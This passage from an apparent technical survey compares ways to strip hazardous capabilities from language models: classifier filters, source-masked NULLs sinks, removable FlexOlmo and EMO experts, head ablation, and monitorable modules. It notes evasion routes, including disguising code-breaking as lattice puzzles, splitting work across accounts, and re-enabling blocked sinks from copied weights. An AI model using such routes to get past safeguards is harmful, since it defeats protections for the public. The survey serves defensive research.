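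Writing the policy is harder. Anthropic published the policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter after the model returned in July. It has four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. Testing cryptographic protocols for research is in the low-risk class, which the filter should often allow, although it blocks a large share of such requests as a safety margin. Finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models cannot find is in the high-risk class. An attempt to break a new signature scheme such as HAWK fits both descriptions, and nobody can tell whether the model will find something new until it has tried.

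As with unlearning, a user could disguise the task as a puzzle about lattices. Over a 60-hour run, most of the text passing through a filter would be mathematics and programming. Classifying the whole session, or reviewing stored conversations later, is more likely to detect the task than classifying each message separately, but a careful attacker could divide the work among several accounts.

Restricted access looks more promising, since relatively few people have a good reason to attack a cipher in use, and employers or universities could vouch for many of them. The developer would still have to decide how much advanced mathematics the public version may do. Delaying or withdrawing the model would postpone that decision. The extra time is more useful for code-breaking than for toxicology, because the owners of vulnerable systems can use it to replace their cryptography.

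## Designs that postpone the choice of category

A developer can add a run-time filter after somebody discovers a hazard, but the filter leaves the ability in the weights. GRAM's modules let the developer remove knowledge, but only in categories chosen before training. Ideally, a developer would divide up the model's knowledge during training without deciding what is dangerous, and choose afterwards what to remove.

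*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a design called NULLs that comes close to postponing the choice of category. The developer labels text by source instead of danger. A source can be a single document, everything from one publisher, or a cluster of documents on similar topics. After training, the developer can switch off any source.

### A mask for every source

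NULLs changes only the MLP layers. It divides the neurons in each layer into a shared backbone, which is active for all text, and a pool of sinks, of which only a few are active at a time. When the model trains on a document, the program feeds the source's identifier into a pseudo-random number generator, which picks the same sinks every time it gets that identifier. If a is the list of neuron activations for a document from source s, the layer passes on

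a ⊙ M_s,

where ⊙ means multiplying element by element. The mask M_s is 1 for every backbone neuron and for the source's own sinks, and 0 for all other sinks. Training is otherwise ordinary.

In the main experiment, each layer had 500 backbone neurons and 8,000 sinks, and each source used 100 of the sinks. There are about 10²³² ways to choose 100 sinks from 8,000, so millions of sources can each have their own mask without extra neurons, whereas GRAM needs a new group of neurons for each category.

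A user's prompt has no source identifier, so the program compares the prompt with a numerical summary of each source and switches on the sinks of the closest one. To unlearn a source, the developer removes it from the list of candidates, and the program uses the next closest source. The developer can also delete a source permanently by zeroing its sinks.

### Why facts from one source settle in the sinks

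No one labels the facts that are specific to a source. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan explained in *Memorization Sinks* (2025) that these facts end up in the sinks because of how models learn and forget.

Suppose only one article gives the year a village church was built. Each time the model trains on that article, the backbone and the article's sinks both learn a little about the date. The model then trains on millions of other articles, all of which change the backbone, and some of those changes overwrite the date. A given sink is active for only one in 80 of these articles, so it forgets less. After several passes through the data, the sinks predict the date well enough that the error is small. The backbone then has little left to learn, as in absorption, and what it had learned about the date fades. But if many articles mention the date, each one reinforces it in the backbone, which retains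 it.

The 2025 experiments support this explanation. The researchers tracked the loss on one text that the model saw every 40 training steps. An ordinary model's loss swung up and down as it repeatedly learned and forgot the text. The swings were smaller in a model with sinks.

They also tried a more obvious design, in which repeated texts could update only the reserved neurons and all other texts could update only the other neurons. The model learned more slowly, and deleting the reserved neurons damaged it, much as deleting the virology neurons had damaged Cloud and colleagues' model. Sinks avoid both problems because the backbone learns from all the text and cannot rely on any particular sink being active. The identifiers have to be mostly consistent. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats had a wrong identifier, but it isolated the texts much less well when half did.

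### Removing one Wikipedia article

Ghosal and colleagues trained a NULLs model with a billion parameters on Wikipedia, and treated each of its roughly six million articles as a separate source. They turned sentences from the articles into fill-in-the-blank questions and measured

truth ratio = probability of the right answer ÷ average probability of plausible wrong answers,

with an adjustment for the length of the answers. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

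Switching off an article's sinks reduced the ratio to nearly zero for most facts that appeared only in that article, but hardly changed it for facts that other articles also contained. Some facts unique to the article survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict those, presumably from related knowledge. Overall, switching off the sinks had about the same effect as retraining without the article. Gradient ascent and NPO did much worse because they damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

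The design did not measurably reduce performance at this size. On four general benchmarks, the NULLs model averaged 56.0%, and an ordinary model with the same number of parameters averaged 55.5%.

### Removing the Harry Potter books

In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model of the same size on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. They sorted the web text into 5,000 clusters by topic and made the books one more cluster. With that cluster's sinks off, the model predicted text from the books about as well as a model trained on the web text alone. Given the first sentence of the series, it went on to describe a city council meeting, whereas it mentioned Hogwarts when the sinks were on.

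The relearning test gave the same result. The researchers fine-tuned each model on part of the books and measured its loss on the rest. An ordinary model treated with NPO recovered within 10 steps, whereas the NULLs model relearned the books about as slowly as the model that had never seen them. Adversarial prompts optimised to draw out passages from the books also worked no better on the NULLs model than on the model that had never seen them. By these tests, the method removed the books without requiring a list of hazards.

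However, the researchers had put the books in their own cluster before training, so the source matched the removal request exactly. Ghosal and colleagues describe requests that match no source as an open problem. They also did not test models much larger than a billion parameters or check whether the separation survives instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Toxicology spread over thousands of sources

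Suppose a developer trains a NULLs model with every document as its own source, and toxicology later turns out to be dangerous. The developer can then run a classifier over the training text to find the toxicology papers and block their sinks, without having foreseen the hazard before training. Based on the Wikipedia results, the model should lose facts that appear in only one paper.

Ghosal and colleagues tested the removal of single articles and of one cluster, but never of hundreds of related sources, so we can only infer what would happen to the rest of the subject. Textbooks, databases and review articles repeat the main facts of toxicology. If the explanation above is right, those facts are in the backbone, which nobody can switch off. Storing widely repeated facts there works well for copyright, because a newspaper can have its article removed without erasing the model's knowledge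 of an event that every other newspaper covered. But it makes a dangerous subject harder to remove, because the best-known facts about poisons are probably also the most useful to a poisoner.

The Wikipedia experiment leaves some doubt about where shared facts are stored. When the researchers switched off an article's sinks, the program switched on those of the most similar article. That article may have contained the same fact, so blocking every toxicology source at once might remove more knowledge than the results for single articles suggest.

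Permanent deletion would cause a different problem. With the Wikipedia settings, each sink serves about 75,000 articles, and zeroing the sinks of n articles destroys on average a share

1 − (1 − 1/80)ⁿ

of the whole pool. That is 1.25% for one article but 92% for 200. For a subject with thousands of papers, the developer could only block the masks and leave the sinks in place. This would work on the company's own servers, but anyone with a copy of the weights and the mask generator could switch the sinks back on.

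Larger sources would suit toxicology better. If the sources were topic clusters, a fact repeated in many toxicology papers might occur in only one or two clusters, and it should be stored in their sinks. A program can form the clusters automatically, so nobody has to know in advance which ones are dangerous. The result resembles the list of narrow categories that Roland and colleagues tested, but with thousands of entries instead of twenty. However, the developer still has to fix the clusters before training, and toxicology could be spread over clusters about medicine, farming and industrial chemicals. Removing all of them would also remove a lot of harmless knowledge.

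NULLs would do little about code-breaking, because many sources reinforce the mathematics and programming it depends on, so these skills stay in the backbone.

### Experts that a developer can leave out

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia et al., 2025) keeps datasets apart more strictly. It starts with a public model of 7 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of web text. The owner of a private dataset copies the model's MLP layers and trains the copy, called an expert, on that dataset while the public model stays frozen. Because every expert trains alongside the same frozen model, the experts work together when combined.

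The full version has seven experts, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The developer can withdraw a dataset by dropping its expert, because no other expert has trained on that data. Dropping the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on unrelated tasks. *Breaking the Language Model Monolith* (Shi, 2026) reports that a group of cancer centres is using the design to train a model on patient records that must stay inside each institution.

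Before training an expert, the developer has to choose its text but doesn't have to decide which text is dangerous. Many toxicology papers would probably be in the academic expert's training data. Dropping that expert would also remove what it learned from papers on every other science, so retraining it without toxicology would be better. Each expert trains on 50 billion tokens, a twentieth of what the public model needs, so this would take much less compute than a complete new run. But the public model's web text surely contains some toxicology too, and the developer cannot drop the public model.

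The results on mathematics and coding are relevant to code-breaking. The public model scored 8 out of 100 on two mathematics benchmarks and 1 on four coding benchmarks. With experts for mathematics, code and educational text, the scores rose to 51 and 17. So removable experts can hold a large part of a general skill if the developer keeps the relevant text out of the public model's training data. But a model without those experts would be nearly useless for mathematics and programming. The skills also overlap. A model with extra training only on mathematics scored 18 on coding, close to the 22 scored by a model with extra training only on code. Removing the code expert could therefore leave much of the coding ability in place.

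*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) objects that fixed domains need labels for all the training text and make a model less flexible. In the paper's model, groups of experts form without such labels. Each layer has 128 experts, and all the tokens in a document must use experts from the same limited pool. Documents on similar subjects come to use similar pools, so training requires only the boundaries between documents. After training, a developer can find the experts for a subject with as little as one example question. Keeping only the most relevant quarter of the experts lowered scores on that subject by about one percentage point, compared with 10 points in an ordinary mixture-of-experts model.

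Of the designs here that need special training, EMO leaves the most choices until after training. But Wang and colleagues tested keeping the experts for a subject, whereas removing a hazardous capability requires removing its experts. A quarter of the experts may be enough to answer biology questions while the other three quarters also contain some knowledge of biology. One expert and the attention layers are always active and could contain knowledge of toxicology too. To remove code-breaking, the developer would again have to remove the experts for mathematics and code.

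### Cutting a capability out of an ordinary model

If a capability happens to depend on a few parts of an ordinary model, the developer can remove those parts without having planned for it. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (Bair, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for such parts among the attention heads of six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

Testing every head separately is slow, since a model can have over a thousand. Bair and colleagues instead switched off random groups of heads, measured the score on a task each time, and fitted the equation

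score ≈ β₀ + Σⱼ Φⱼxⱼ,

where β₀ is the normal score, Φⱼ is 1 if head j is off and 0 otherwise, and xⱼ is the effect of switching it off. The fitting method assumes that most heads have no effect, so 100 measurements can be enough to find the few that matter.

In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, zeroing five attention heads lowered the score on school mathematics problems by 41 percentage points and general language scores by only one. Coding ability was less concentrated in a few heads in that model, whose coding score fell by 12 points, but a small Qwen model's coding score fell by 49.

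Hazardous knowledge was much harder to find. No method greatly lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score on the WMDP benchmark. In two smaller models, zeroing a single head lowered the WMDP score to chance, but it also lowered the score on MMLU, the general exam, to chance. The researchers concluded that the head probably helps the models answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. A developer who had looked only at the WMDP score might have believed the hazard was gone.

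This approach therefore looks poor for toxicology. It seems more promising for code-breaking, because mathematics and code do depend on identifiable heads, but removing those heads would damage the model's mathematics and coding for all users. It also might not stop a code-breaker. Two of the most important heads in the Llama model attend to the numbers in a sum, and a model with mathematical software doesn't need to do its own sums.

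Bair and colleagues say that they damaged the models to find out where abilities are located, not to remove them reliably. The heads are necessary for a task but not sufficient, which means that much of the ability is elsewhere in the model. The effect of removing a head also does not explain what that head does. *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) reports that removing up to three heads can improve a model, in one case raising its arithmetic score from 70% to 84%.

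It is hard to check whether an unlearning method has found the right weights, because nobody knows where an ordinary model stores a fact. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They trained models of 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, and let the data about each group of people change only a randomly chosen 5% of most of the weights. They then applied three unlearning methods and checked which weights changed.

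The measure is the chance that a weight chosen for the unwanted details has a higher change score than a weight outside that set, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of the three methods scored only 0.515, although it was good at stopping the model from giving out the addresses. A simple method that used the researchers' information about where the chosen weights were scored 0.915. After further fine-tuning on other people's details, the model treated with this method also leaked the fewest email addresses, but it did no better on phone and licence numbers than the model treated with the best ordinary method.

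These results suggest that knowing where a fact is stored helps to remove it, and that current unlearning methods don't find that location. The test did not include Bair and colleagues' method, and a real model may not store a fact in any small set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues suggest that, for sensitive data, it may be better to confine what the model memorises to chosen parameters during training.

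### Converting a finished model

A developer could also try to turn a finished model into a modular one. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, propose separating dangerous abilities into modules mainly so that a monitor can see when a model uses them. They would prefer to build the modules in from the start, but also consider copying parts of an existing model and training the copies as specialists. They expect this to separate abilities less well and to require some unlearning in the parts that should not have the dangerous ability. They suggest testing it on a small open model, but had not done so when they published the proposal in November 2026.

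Conversion requires no decisions before the original training, and developers can choose the category as late as the conversion itself. For toxicology, conversion would have the same problem as adding a module to the finished model, because the core already contains the knowledge. As with REM, removing that knowledge would depend on unlearning, which fine-tuning could undo.

For code-breaking, the developer would have to decide which abilities to move out of the core. Watts and Sokol acknowledge that a model may combine harmless abilities into a dangerous one, and call this a real concern for companies that rely on deleting modules to remove dangerous abilities. They are more hopeful about monitoring, because they expect a model trained this way to use the specialist module whenever it helps with the task. Monitoring a code-breaking module might therefore reveal some attempts to break a cipher,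 even if deleting the module would not prevent them.
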